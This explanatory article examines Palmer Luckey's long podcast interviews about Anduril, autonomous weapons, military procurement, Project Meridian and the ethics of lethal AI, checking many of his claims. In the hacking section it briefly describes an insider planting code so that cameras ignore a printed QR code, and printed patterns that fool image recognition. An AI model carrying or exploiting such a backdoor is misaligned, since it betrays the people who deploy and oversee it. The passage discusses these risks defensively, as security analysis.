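# Palmer Luckey's long podcast interviews on AI weapons and defense

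## Who is Palmer Luckey, and where has he set out his views at length?

Palmer Luckey (born 1992) is an American inventor and businessman who founded Oculus, which made virtual reality headsets, and Anduril Industries, which makes AI-guided weapons, aircraft and sensors for the United States and its allies. Since 2023 he has argued in long podcast interviews that the United States should build weapons that can choose their own targets, that it should arm its allies against China instead of fighting for them, and that technology companies should work with the armed forces.

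Luckey comes from Long Beach, California, where his father sold cars and his mother homeschooled him. He told the interviewer Sasha Ingber in SpyCast's *Palmer Luckey on the Next Generation of Intelligence* (2026) that he started community college at 14 and began building headsets at 15. As a teenager, he lied about his age to work at an Army-funded research center on Bravemind, a program that used virtual reality to treat veterans with post-traumatic stress. Facebook bought Oculus for $2 billion in 2014, when he was 21.

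Facebook dismissed Luckey in March 2017. The previous September, the press had reported that he had given $10,000 to Nimble America, a group campaigning online for Donald Trump, and Luckey says the company fired him for the donation. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in 2018 that political views were not the reason. Luckey founded Anduril with several partners later in 2017. Peter Robinson asked him why in an interview on 7 May 2026, transcribed by the Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford. Luckey talked about Bravemind, where he said he had first seen how badly the military buys things, and about a "national divorce" between Silicon Valley and the armed forces. He did not mention the dismissal. The two accounts are compatible, since the dismissal explains why he was free in 2017 and Bravemind may explain why he went into weapons.

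### What Anduril sells

The company's central product is Lattice, software that combines sensor data and guides vehicles and weapons, both Anduril's own and other makers'. Around it Anduril builds aircraft, underwater vehicles, defenses against drones, and loitering munitions, which are weapons that fly to an area, watch from above and then strike a target. Its best-known aircraft is Fury, one of the uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, that the US Air Force is buying to fly alongside piloted fighters. When Robinson read out a list of product lines, Luckey complained that it left out underground warfare, augmented reality, exoskeletons and small arms. He added that Anduril has a second showroom that only the government may enter.

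Luckey described EagleEye, a soldier's helmet with a see-through display, at length on SpyCast. It gathers what other soldiers, aircraft and satellites have detected and shows the wearer only what matters, such as the position of an enemy or of a man with a radio trigger for a bomb. Sensors clip on and off, so one member of a squad can carry a thermal imager and another a detector for explosive residue.

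Much of the argument about Anduril concerns its autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon because a person steers it by radio. The radio link makes it vulnerable to jamming, in which an enemy blocks the signals.

### How the company makes money, and what Luckey stands to gain

Older contractors often work on cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays a supplier's costs and adds a profit on top. Luckey objects that this penalizes suppliers for cutting costs. In his example, a clever engineer learns to build a $6 million item for $3 million. At a 6 percent profit, the supplier's earnings on each item would fall from $360,000 to $180,000. He compares the arrangement to renovating a house with a builder whose fee grows with the bill.

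The comparison goes too far. Federal law has long banned contracts that set the fee as a running percentage of what the supplier spends. On a typical cost-plus contract, the two sides agree on the fee, or a formula for it, at the start, based on estimated costs, so an overrun does not automatically raise the profit. A weaker version of Luckey's point is still serious, because a supplier has little reason to bring down the estimate on which its next fee will be based.

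Luckey told Robinson that Anduril is a "defense product company," not a defense contractor. It decides what to build, pays for development and offers the government a finished product at a set price, so it keeps any savings and takes the loss if nobody buys. Luckey says Anduril put $900 million of its own money into Fury and its factory before beating Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to the contract. He does not think this method suits everything. When asked whether the Pentagon should run entirely on his systems, he said no and gave nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers as exceptions. He said no company can spend $14 billion on a ship in the hope that its only possible customer will want it. He also excluded research on defenses against biological weapons, where a private firm would profit from an outbreak.

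In the same interview, Luckey said that Anduril puts "100%" of its revenue back into research and development, compared with 1 to 3 percent at other defense companies. This cannot be literally true, since revenue also has to pay for materials and assembly workers. A few minutes later he said, more plausibly, that Anduril's most mature products earn a margin of about 40 percent, which pays for new products.

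He also said that these products sell for a tenth of what competitors charge and still earn more "absolute dollars." A competitor selling an item for $1 million at a 6 percent margin would make $60,000. Anduril, selling its equivalent for $100,000 at a 40 percent margin, would make $40,000. With that margin, Anduril earns more per item only if the competitor's margin is below 4 percent. Luckey may have meant total profit, which could be higher if the low price brings in many more orders.

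Not every customer has agreed that the products are "better and faster and cheaper." In the openly hostile article *The Future of War Is These Four Jerks, Apparently*, McKay (2026) points to press reports of faulty Anduril hardware and to Army worries about "fundamental security" problems in a communications system.

Robinson put Anduril's revenue at $1 billion in 2024 and a projected $4.3 billion for 2026, and its valuation at around $60 billion. That valuation is about fourteen times the projected 2026 revenue, and the company does not yet make an overall profit. Investors pay that much because they expect governments to buy far more from Anduril, so Luckey has a large personal stake in the policies he recommends. Anduril would gain business from more autonomous weapons, fewer cost-plus contracts and more arms for allies, and it could hire engineers who leave advertising companies for defense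 work.

Luckey's financial stake is clearest in his best-known slogan, that the United States should stop being the world's policeman and become the "world's gun store," arming allies instead of fighting for them. He owns part of a company that sells weapons. He told Robinson that a gun store has to deliver on time, keep things in stock, and remember that customers can also go to China or Russia.

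Luckey's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong. He told Ingber that Ukraine tried to buy Anduril's border surveillance equipment before the 2022 invasion, while the State Department thought Russia was bluffing. In that case, the forecast that favored his business was also the more accurate one. But listeners have good reason to check his numbers, and it matters whether his interviewer does.

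### The interviews

The main conversations run from about forty minutes to almost four hours.

| Date | Program | Host and setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | a16z podcast | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anduril |
| June 2024 | Pirate Wires | Technology and politics outlet founded by Mike Solana |
| February 2025 | Shawn Ryan Show, episode 171 | Shawn Ryan, a former Navy SEAL; 3 hours 49 minutes |
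| October 2025 | Joe Rogan Experience, episode 2394 | Joe Rogan, comedian; general-interest show |
| March 2026 | The Axios Show | The news company Axios |
| 7 April 2026 | SpyCast, episode 727 | Sasha Ingber, for the International Spy Museum; intelligence work, EagleEye, soldiers' reliance on AI |
| 7 May 2026 (recording) | Uncommon Knowledge | Peter Robinson, for the Hoover Institution, at the Reagan Library; military purchasing, China, arming allies |

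He has also been a guest on Big Technology, journalist Alex Kantrowitz's podcast. The conversations are easier to follow with two government terms in mind. Civil-military fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology and industry available to its armed forces. A supply-chain risk designation is a US government label that restricts the use of a company's products in defense work.

Luckey likes podcasts because they let people bypass the press. The format gives him room to lay out a whole chain of reasoning that a newspaper would cut to a sentence. But there is no reporter to check his figures with someone else, and several of these hosts are poorly placed to check them. Andreessen Horowitz, an Anduril investor, profits if the company does. Solana has been an executive at Founders Fund, another investor. Even the Spy Museum was exhibiting Anduril's EagleEye when Ingber interviewed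 Luckey.

Ryan, who had the most time, seldom challenged Luckey's figures. Ingber pressed hardest, at least in that she repeated her questions. She asked what Anduril does for the intelligence agencies, and Luckey replied that the intelligent thing would be to stop talking. She protested that they were on a podcast. She then listed American intelligence failures, including the misjudgment of Ukraine's ability to defend itself, and asked what Anduril could contribute. He answered with a story about stolen Russian night-vision equipment, some of which he owns. When she asked again, he named surveillance and telecommunications but again gave no specifics.

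Ingber got further when she asked whether an AI helmet might put soldiers on autopilot. Luckey first treated this as a question about information overload, then answered it directly. He said that if a system finds 99 percent of enemies, a soldier who depends on it may stop watching for the rest, and that he did not know how that would play out. It is one of the franker admissions in these interviews. Ingber also raised the danger of hacking, but she left some smaller claims unchallenged. For example, Luckey told her that Anduril's 2017 pitch to investors quoted a remark Vladimir Putin had made "a few years prior," that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin made that remark in September 2017, the same year as the pitch.

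Robinson is friendlier and had an audience in the room. He raised a warning about AI in war from former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, and his broad questions often drew useful answers. But he did not press Luckey on his claims. When Luckey said that Anduril could turn a profit at any moment, Robinson replied, "this is your problem. I'm happy with it all." The only factual correction in their discussion of Fury came from Luckey. He called its 556 days from contract to first flight the fastest development of a new fighter ever, then immediately added that this was "not quite true," because a Korean War program might have matched it.

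### Project Meridian and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Luckey told Robinson that a larger-than-life man in a Hawaiian shirt probably does better at the Pentagon than he should. Less than five months later he had a formal role there. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech to troops at Quantico, Virginia, and launched Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare. McKay reported that Luckey is co-directing it with Elon Musk and Newt Gingrich, the former speaker of the House. In a memorandum, Hegseth asked the group to identify the weapons and technologies American forces will need and to propose ways to start "developing, testing and fielding" them. The findings are due on 28 January 2027.

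In the same speech, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, which puts it on the level of the commands that run American nuclear forces and cyber operations. A four-star officer should be leading it by 1 October 2027, according to the department's press release, as summarized in *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (Newsroom America, 2026). Its job is to spread autonomous and robotic systems through all the services. Hegseth said it would have its own budget and authority to buy equipment, and he called for "mass drones" cheap enough to put an enemy at a cost disadvantage. Anduril sells drones of this kind, so the command could become a very large customer.

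Critics objected at once. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, wrote that Meridian puts weapons merchants in charge of planning the military's future, and quoted a former Pentagon official who expects the new command to be "a fiasco financially." The watchdog groups Project On Government Oversight, Public Citizen, and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington sued on 2 November. Their *Complaint* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) points to Luckey's and Musk's financial interests in major defense contractors and says that Meridian has already met at least twice behind closed doors.

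The groups' legal case rests on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a government committee with outside members to have a charter, open its meetings and records to the public, and be fairly balanced in its membership. The act does not ban members with something to sell, which seems sensible, since many of the people who know most about autonomous weapons make them. It addresses the conflict of interest by requiring balanced membership and public access to the discussions, and the groups complain that Meridian provides neither.

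In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight said the department describes Meridian as something like a contractor's service. Presumably the department wants to place it outside the act. Amey replied that Hegseth's memorandum does not describe the work that way. The memorandum's language about gathering "top technologists, innovators, business leaders" does sound like a committee. Later in November, the groups announced in Project On Government Oversight's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders* (2026) that they had asked the court to stop the panel and preserve its records before it completes its recommendations.

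## How does he say autonomous weapons work, and are his technical claims sound?

Luckey's technical argument starts from a shortage of people. In the May 2026 interview transcribed by the Hoover Institution, he said that the US Navy needs about a thousand ships, not 300, but will never find three times as many sailors. One person therefore has to direct many machines. He expects some ships to sail with nobody aboard, but more to carry small crews, with software and robots doing most of the jobs. In his examples, an aircraft carrier has 120 people instead of 5,000, and a destroyer has 50 instead of a thousand.

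American destroyers actually carry about 300 people, but the arithmetic still works, since the Navy could run three times as many destroyers with half the sailors if each had a crew of 50. It is less clear that so few people can keep a ship running. The Navy designed its littoral combat ship, a small, fast vessel, for a core crew of 40, and later added sailors because the first crews could not keep up with the work. Luckey wants materials that need less protection against corrosion. He would also store idle autonomous ships in giant wrappers filled with argon until a war came, and he thinks it would take about ten years to get to "the really interesting things."

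### Why each machine has to work alone

A person can steer a machine from a distance only while the radio link works. On SpyCast in April 2026, Luckey said an enemy could jam the link, bomb the building where the operators sit, or send people into Nevada to cut the fiber-optic lines that serve a satellite ground station. A military that needs the whole chain to work all the time would be "very, very fragile," he said, so each machine must carry its own software and be able to finish its mission alone. He added that an enemy who knows the machines can do this has less reason to attack the link.

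The war in Ukraine supports Luckey's main point, because jamming has defeated large numbers of remotely piloted drones there. But autonomy isn't the only remedy. Both armies now fly drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, which nobody can jam and which keeps a person in control. The cable's length limits their range, so this wouldn't work for a missile crossing hundreds of miles of ocean. Luckey's argument is therefore stronger for a war over Taiwan than for trench warfare.

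A drone without a radio link still has to determine its position. Early in the war, Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones, which look like miniature helicopters. In November 2025, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that the drones had struggled against Russian electronic warfare. A person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and interference with satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, replied that "everyone was having problems" and cited an updated model, delivered in December 2023, as evidence that the company had learned from them.

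### What people decide and what Lattice decides

Lattice lets machines work as a group by giving them and their operators one shared picture of what every sensor has detected. On the Shawn Ryan Show in February 2025, Luckey used the example of several missiles attacking a ship and dividing its engine rooms among themselves. In an attack like this, people decide before launch whether to target the ship and how many missiles to fire. After launch, the software works out details such as which missile goes to which engine room. An operator would struggle to do that by radio in the last seconds of flight, even over a perfect link.

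This is a fairly mild case of autonomy, because people have already chosen the ship. If they order the missiles to attack any enemy destroyer in an area, the software also has to identify which vessels are destroyers, and a mistake could kill people whom nobody meant to attack. How often it would make such mistakes is a technical question, separate from the moral question of whether a machine may make that choice.

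Shared software also lets one fault stop many machines at once. In May 2025, more than a dozen Navy drone boats running on Lattice failed to follow their instructions and automatically went idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarized The Wall Street Journal's investigation *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* includes a passage from the investigation that describes people towing boats to shore until nine the next morning. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report that, unless the software configuration was corrected immediately, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life." The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

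Going idle is a sensible response to a fault, and in an exercise it means a lost night's sleep. In a battle, one operator would have lost a dozen boats at once, whereas a dozen separate crews would be unlikely to all make the same mistake at the same time.

### Hacking and over-reliance

Ingber asked on SpyCast whether a weapon that depends on software can be hacked. Luckey said autonomy makes that harder because an autonomous aircraft, unlike a remotely piloted one, doesn't need a radio. He said he could launch a jet with no radios at all, and nobody could reprogram it in flight without physically plugging in a cable.

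That is correct, but a jet without radios also can't share what it sees, divide up targets with other aircraft or receive an order to turn back. Lattice is mostly meant for sharing data. Many of these machines will carry radios and use them when they can, and an enemy can try to break in through the radios.

Luckey gave an example of an insider threat in which an Anduril employee hides code in the company's security cameras so that they don't detect anyone holding up a certain printed QR code. But an enemy can also fool a machine without changing its code. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly shown that printed patterns can make image-recognition software misidentify things.

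Luckey said Anduril guards against insiders by assuming that anyone could become a threat, himself included. Someone might blackmail an employee or compromise a laptop at home. The company therefore divides up information so that one person can do only limited damage. He also told Ingber that Anduril can update its systems in the field every night. That lets the company repair flaws quickly, but it would also let bad code spread quickly. Luckey concluded that AI introduces new vulnerabilities, but that the systems are safer overall because they don't have to rely on remote links. He is probably right about jamming, but whether he is right about hacking depends on how well Anduril guards its code before launch, which outsiders can't check.

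He was less sure about soldiers who rely too much on AI. His example was a soldier who trusts a helmet that finds 99 percent of enemies. He called this overreliance a challenge for training and discipline, like false alerts on radar today. He also said people have raised the same fear about every new tool. Socrates opposed writing because it would weaken memory and give readers the appearance of wisdom, and most people now think we are better off with it.

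A hypothetical example defends Luckey better than the comparison with Socrates does. Suppose a soldier without the helmet spots 70 of every 100 enemies. With the helmet, he misses one in 100 if he stops watching for himself, and about one in 300 if he keeps watching and is as likely to spot the enemies the helmet misses as any others. Complacency loses him some detections, but far fewer than the helmet adds. However, unlike the readers Socrates worried about, the soldier faces an enemy who will try to learn what the software overlooks and hide accordingly. The helmet's detection rate could then fall sharply from 99 percent, and a soldier who had stopped looking would not notice.

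### Kissinger's warning and verifiable software

Near the end of the Uncommon Knowledge interview, Robinson read Kissinger's warning about a war between China and the United States. Kissinger thought that nobody could predict how the two countries' AI fighters would behave when they met, and that the world would then face "potentially total destructiveness."

Luckey called the anxiety "very reasonable" but rejected it. He said very smart people can be wrong even in their own fields, and cited Bill Gates saying that 32 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody. (The usual version is 640 kilobytes, and Gates denies saying it.) Luckey said he could build "formally verifiable software" that responds "the exact same way every single time," even if it is based on AI. He thought Kissinger was probably picturing ChatGPT, which hallucinates, and said the AI that flies a fighter jet or tells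 a fishing boat from a Chinese destroyer is radically different. He said a destroyer's heat, outline, electromagnetic emissions and wake are so distinctive that he would bet his life on every detection.

He also said Hollywood has taught people to see a "Terminator" problem. He thinks a conscious machine that looks out for its own interests might arrive someday, but he ranks it far down his list of fears, below biological weapons tailored to ethnic groups and bacteria that destroy food supplies. He told the audience to take his words with a "pound of salt," since he makes billions from weapons, and to ask the military people who write the doctrine, naming the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which is flying Fury.

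Luckey is probably wrong about what Kissinger had in mind. Robinson said the words came from a couple of years before Kissinger's death in November 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022.

Language models can also be made deterministic, so determinism isn't what separates them from flight software. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab got a language model to give an identical answer a thousand times. A system that always gives the same answer can also be wrong every time. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. A British inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile because its flight matched the programmed criteria for one.

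Formal verification offers more than consistency because it proves mathematically that a program meets a written requirement for every input within a stated range. Engineers can do this for some learned flight software, so Luckey's claim has a real basis. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied small neural networks that tell a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network takes a handful of numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. The researchers proved that the networks met several safety requirements and found inputs for which the networks violated others.

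Mathematical proof is much weaker for software that recognizes ships. To prove that the software never mistakes a fishing boat for a destroyer, someone would first have to define mathematically which possible camera images show a destroyer, and nobody knows how to do that. A proof can cover something narrower, for example that slight changes to the pixels of one picture won't change the answer. Engineers can also put a simple, verified program around a learned one to overrule it if the aircraft is about to fly into the ground or leave a permitted area. This makes the aircraft safer but doesn't make its image recognition more accurate.

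Luckey also picked an easy comparison, since a destroyer is several times as long as most fishing boats and carries powerful radars. An ordinary fishing boat would be harder to tell from one working for China's maritime militia, which uses fishing vessels for state purposes, because the two may differ only in their orders.

Perfectly verifying a fighter would not solve Kissinger's problem, which was about fighters on both sides. The biologist Michael Eisen described a harmless version in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Two booksellers were apparently using software to price the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other at about 1.27 times the first's. Both rules were simple and deterministic, but together they raised both prices by about 27 percent a round, until one copy was priced at more than $23 million. Anyone who knew both rules could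 have predicted this, but presumably neither seller knew the other's. Two air forces at war would be in the same position, since each keeps its software secret. The Experimental Operations Unit can fly Fury against an imitation of a Chinese aircraft, but it can't know how the real one will respond.

A better reply from Luckey would have been that human pilots are unpredictable too. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. But the two governments then had days to settle the matter. Autonomous aircraft could respond to each other many times before anyone on the ground understood the first move. If they were built to keep operating without a radio link, which protects them against jamming, a commander might have no way to call them back, and that makes Kissinger's warning more serious.

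Testing finds some faults that analysis misses, though it can be expensive. A prototype of General Atomics' YFQ-42A, Fury's direct competitor, crashed shortly after takeoff in April 2026. Flights resumed about six weeks later with a software fix, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

### Fury

Luckey's count of 556 days from contract to first flight fits the record. The Air Force awarded the contract in April 2024, and *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reported the flight on 31 October 2025. That is very fast. The F-35, a far more complicated piloted fighter, took about five years.

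But Fury's development was not the fastest for a new fighter, even with Luckey's exception for the Korean War. General Atomics won its contract at the same time as Anduril and flew its aircraft in August 2025, two months before Fury. Luckey also discounted some of the quickest past fighters because they derived from earlier designs, but Fury had a head start too, since it began as an aircraft to play the enemy in pilot training at Blue Force Technologies, a small company that Anduril bought in 2023. In Anduril's favor, Losey noted the company's emphasis on semi-autonomous flight from the first test.

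The Air Force has since committed to the aircraft, giving production contracts to both Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026 after inviting Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to bid again. It plans to buy more than 150 of the two types by the end of the decade and eventually to field about 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft. The price is classified, but Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted an Air Force official as saying that it meets or beats the goal of a third of the price of an F-35, or roughly $30 million. In July, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the first Fury built in Ohio had left the production line. By September, Fury had flown alongside F-35s, but according to *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026), Anduril was still working toward demonstrating true teamwork with a piloted aircraft.

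Luckey calls Fury an autonomous fighter jet and told Ingber that Lattice is the brain of everything Anduril makes. The U.S. Air Force's announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, describes the aircraft as "semi-autonomous" and the software as a separate purchase. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to provide the software, and the Air Force plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027, so Fury could fly on a competitor's software. The Air Force will pay the full license fee only if the software gives its crews a capability they need, which is a better test of the software than Luckey's podcast claims.

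### The test and battlefield record

Anduril's smaller drones have already been used in war. In March 2025 Luckey said that Altius, a winged drone that can watch an area or serve as a loitering munition, had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets." Neither he nor Anduril has published evidence that would let anyone check the figure.

Other accounts conflict. The Wall Street Journal reported that soldiers of Ukraine's security service stopped using Altius drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets. Britain's Defense Ministry, which arranged a £30 million contract to send Ukraine more, told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy had "expressed their satisfaction with them." Both could be true, since the navy received a later batch for use over the Black Sea. Ukraine's armed forces would not comment.

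Reuters also cited a Ukrainian minister who said that 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made. Most were cheap, short-range machines, so the figure is weak evidence of Altius's quality, but it suggests that Anduril has had a small part in the war that Luckey cites as experience.

Some tests of Anduril's drones have gone badly. In November 2025, one Altius fell 8,000 feet to the ground at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and a second spiraled down in another test. In January 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. An Army spokesman said the drone had performed strongly in cold, in heat and at altitude, but needed better power management in extreme cold.

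Anduril replied that failures are the purpose of testing. Prior called the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. The company also complained about a wave of critical coverage, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Reed Albergotti of Semafor largely took Anduril's side in December 2025, writing that the company is "doing very well" if test failures are the biggest complaint against it.

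This is a good defense of the crashes in tests. A company that never crashes a prototype is probably testing too gently, and a few crashes mean little without the total number of flights. Reuters could not establish how many Altius flights had failed, and Anduril gave the hours but not the results. The defense doesn't cover the failures in Ukraine, where soldiers needed the drones to work. It only partly covers the drone boats, because the sailors complained that Anduril's representatives had misguided them.

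Anduril has also had successes. According to press reports collected in OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025), the Army chose Lattice in November 2025 to control weapons that shoot down drones, after a test with a perfect score. On the day of the Altius demonstration at Eglin, the Pentagon announced a purchase of more Altius drones worth up to $50 million. The customers with the best access to the test data keep buying, which is some evidence that the systems work, though weaker evidence than published results would be.

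### Robots and Navy SEALs

Luckey has been much more cautious about robots on foot. In February 2025 he told Shawn Ryan, a former SEAL, that they were 30 to 50 years or more from replacing a Navy SEAL. Robots will probably take longer to replace people on land than in the air, because a jet crosses mostly empty sky, while a SEAL has to swim, climb, open doors and deal with frightened strangers in the dark.

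Even so, 30 years is a long time to forecast. Carmakers have already begun testing humanoid robots (Figure's at BMW and Apptronik's at Mercedes-Benz), though a production line is far more orderly than a raid. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, seems to expect faster change than Luckey did. He told Semafor in December 2025 that robotics was about where ChatGPT had been "back in the day," and that machines able to learn and adapt in the physical world would be "transformative."

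## What is his moral case for lethal AI, and who does he think should set its limits?

Luckey thinks a country gains no moral advantage by keeping AI out of its weapons. He made the case while answering questions after *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, a TED talk he gave in April 2025. The interviewer mentioned people who want no killer robots at all. "I love killer robots," Luckey replied. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

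1. If a country is going to use force, it has a duty to kill as few people wrongly as it can.
2. Weapons with good sensors and AI kill fewer people wrongly than weapons without them.
3. So a country that refuses AI weapons is no more moral than one that uses them, and may be less so.

Luckey's standard example is the land mine. He sees no "moral high ground" in refusing AI if the result is a mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armor. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* reports his premise that anyone who talks about killing people needs to be "minimizing the amount of collateral damage."

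Luckey told the TED audience to judge lethal AI "problem by problem," asking each time whether the use is ethical and whether people are taking responsibility for it. That position is narrower than "I love killer robots" suggests. He called ruling out the whole category in advance "an abdication of responsibility."

Some critics reject the argument's first premise because they don't think the number of wrongful deaths is all that matters. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, because they have no morality and cannot die. On this view, an autonomous weapon wrongs the person it kills even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. But an artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider its victims as individuals either, so the objection would also condemn much of ordinary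 warfare.

### The land mine and the alternatives

A land mine is about the easiest weapon to improve on, since it explodes no matter who or what sets it off. More than 160 countries responded by joining the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans one kind, the anti-personnel mine. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

Luckey's example holds up fairly well against this objection. A mine meant for armor is an anti-vehicle mine, which the treaty allows. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states also decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. Armies are going to lay mines, so it is better if those mines usually spare buses.

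How much better mines that classify vehicles are than ordinary ones depends on the traffic. Suppose 1,000 vehicles cross a mined stretch of road and only 10 are military. Ordinary mines attack any vehicle, so about 99 of every 100 they destroy are civilian. Mines that classify each vehicle correctly 99 percent of the time would attack about 10 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones. That is an enormous improvement, but half the vehicles attacked would still be civilian. A commander who would never put ordinary mines on a school bus route might also be willing to put classifying mines there, and they could then kill children who would otherwise have been safe from mines.

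For most of what Anduril sells, the alternative is a weapon that a person aims, or no attack at all. Luckey gave a stronger example for those cases in a 2024 talk at Pepperdine University, reported by Gizmodo. He asked what moral victory there is in using larger bombs, with more collateral damage, because the rules forbid systems that can get past jamming and strike precisely.

Physics supports his argument. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the mass of the explosive. If jamming doubles a bomb's miss distance, the bomb needs about eight times as much explosive to compensate, and it endangers about four times the area.

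However, this argument supports precise guidance, which doesn't require a machine to choose the target. A person can pick a building before launch, and the software can find it by comparing camera images with a stored picture. Luckey needs another argument for letting software decide which building to hit. He could say that some targets move, or appear only after the radio link is lost.

The second premise is an empirical claim that could be true of some weapons and not others. The roboticist Ronald Arkin gives a good reason to think it will sometimes be true. A robot doesn't panic or want revenge, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. Testing the premise would require comparing the mistakes machines and soldiers make under the same conditions, against an enemy trying to fool both, and Anduril doesn't publish figures like that.

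Luckey's own assurances shouldn't fill the gap. In the 2023 podcast interview *Palmer Luckey*, Luckey answered "100%" when Walker suggested that his predictions were partly advocacy. He said he is not a journalist and has no obligation to be even-handed about the facts. He was talking about technology in general, but there is little reason to exempt the technology he sells.

### Who answers for a mistake

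Luckey's own test is whether people take responsibility for the use of force. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can do so for a sufficiently autonomous weapon, because the programmers did not choose the target, the commander could not foresee the choice, and punishing a machine is pointless. Human Rights Watch made a legal version of the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). Criminal law mostly punishes commanders for harm they intended or should have foreseen, and American law makes it hard to sue military contractors over defective designs.

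The contractors' protection comes largely from a 1988 Supreme Court case, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, and depends on the government having approved the design. Anduril designs its products before the government buys them, so it might find that defense harder to use.

Sparrow's objection is weak against missiles that only divide a ship's engine rooms among themselves, because an officer chose the ship and is responsible for sinking it. The objection is stronger when the officer orders an attack on anything in an area that looks like a destroyer, though even then the officer can be blamed for using a weapon without knowing how often it makes mistakes.

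Speed is a bigger problem for Luckey's test. He told Walker that coalition forces in the War on Terror made perhaps a thousand important decisions in a year, and that in a Pacific war AI should let the United States make a thousand in an afternoon. Over a five-hour afternoon, that is one every 18 seconds. A single commander working at that pace would be approving whatever the software suggested. Fifty commanders sharing the work would have 15 minutes for each decision, which might be enough to think, but Luckey wants fewer people directing more machines.

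He described the same pressure on SpyCast in April 2026, during the war with Iran. He said AI had let American forces find targets and organize strikes much faster than Iran expected, even with traditional weapons, and that "human level speed limits" were a large part of what still slowed them down. Some of that delay is surely waste, such as retyping coordinates from one system into another, but some of it is the time people spend checking.

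Ingber asked Luckey whether he worries about his technology failing and people dying. Luckey said the stakes "can really grind on you." He said Anduril catches most faults in testing but some get into the field, and he tells employees that their best "won't be perfect, but it needs to be damn close." This is a decent account of how an engineer should feel, but Luckey doesn't say in that answer who would be accountable to the family of someone killed by a fault that testing missed.

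Luckey takes the objection seriously at least for facial recognition, which he has doubts about because it is unclear who is responsible when it misidentifies someone. Critics say the same about autonomous weapons in general. He could correctly reply that a destroyer is far easier to recognize than a face, but that affects how often errors happen, not who is responsible for them.

### Would these weapons make war likelier?

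Even if AI reduces wrongful deaths per strike, total wrongful deaths could rise, because governments might order more strikes when the machines are cheap and no pilots die. If AI halved the wrongful deaths per strike and a government then ordered three times as many strikes, wrongful deaths would rise by half.

Luckey himself has supplied some of the evidence for this. He told Ingber that Americans don't have "another D-Day" in them, and that he doubted they would now agree to die by the hundreds of thousands for any place. If he is right, the fear of casualties is one of the main things keeping the United States out of large wars, and autonomous weapons would weaken that fear.

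Luckey's moral case for lethal AI is deterrence. In the TED talk, he said that countries go to war only when they disagree about who would win, so weapons that make the outcome obvious prevent wars. The historian Geoffrey Blainey made a similar argument in *The Causes of War* (1973). It explains a good deal, including why Russia invaded Ukraine expecting a quick victory, but it doesn't explain every war. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected to be weaker if they waited, even though some of them doubted that Japan could win a long war.

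Walker also raised the problem that nobody can show off software in a military parade. An enemy can count ships but can't see how good their targeting is, so the two sides may disagree more about who would win. Luckey replied that the United States can demonstrate its capabilities in exercises, which China watches. He said a few secrets are useful, but hiding too much could leave China overconfident and cause an unnecessary war. That is sensible, but exercises also show an enemy what to prepare for, so armed forces will want to hold back what works best.

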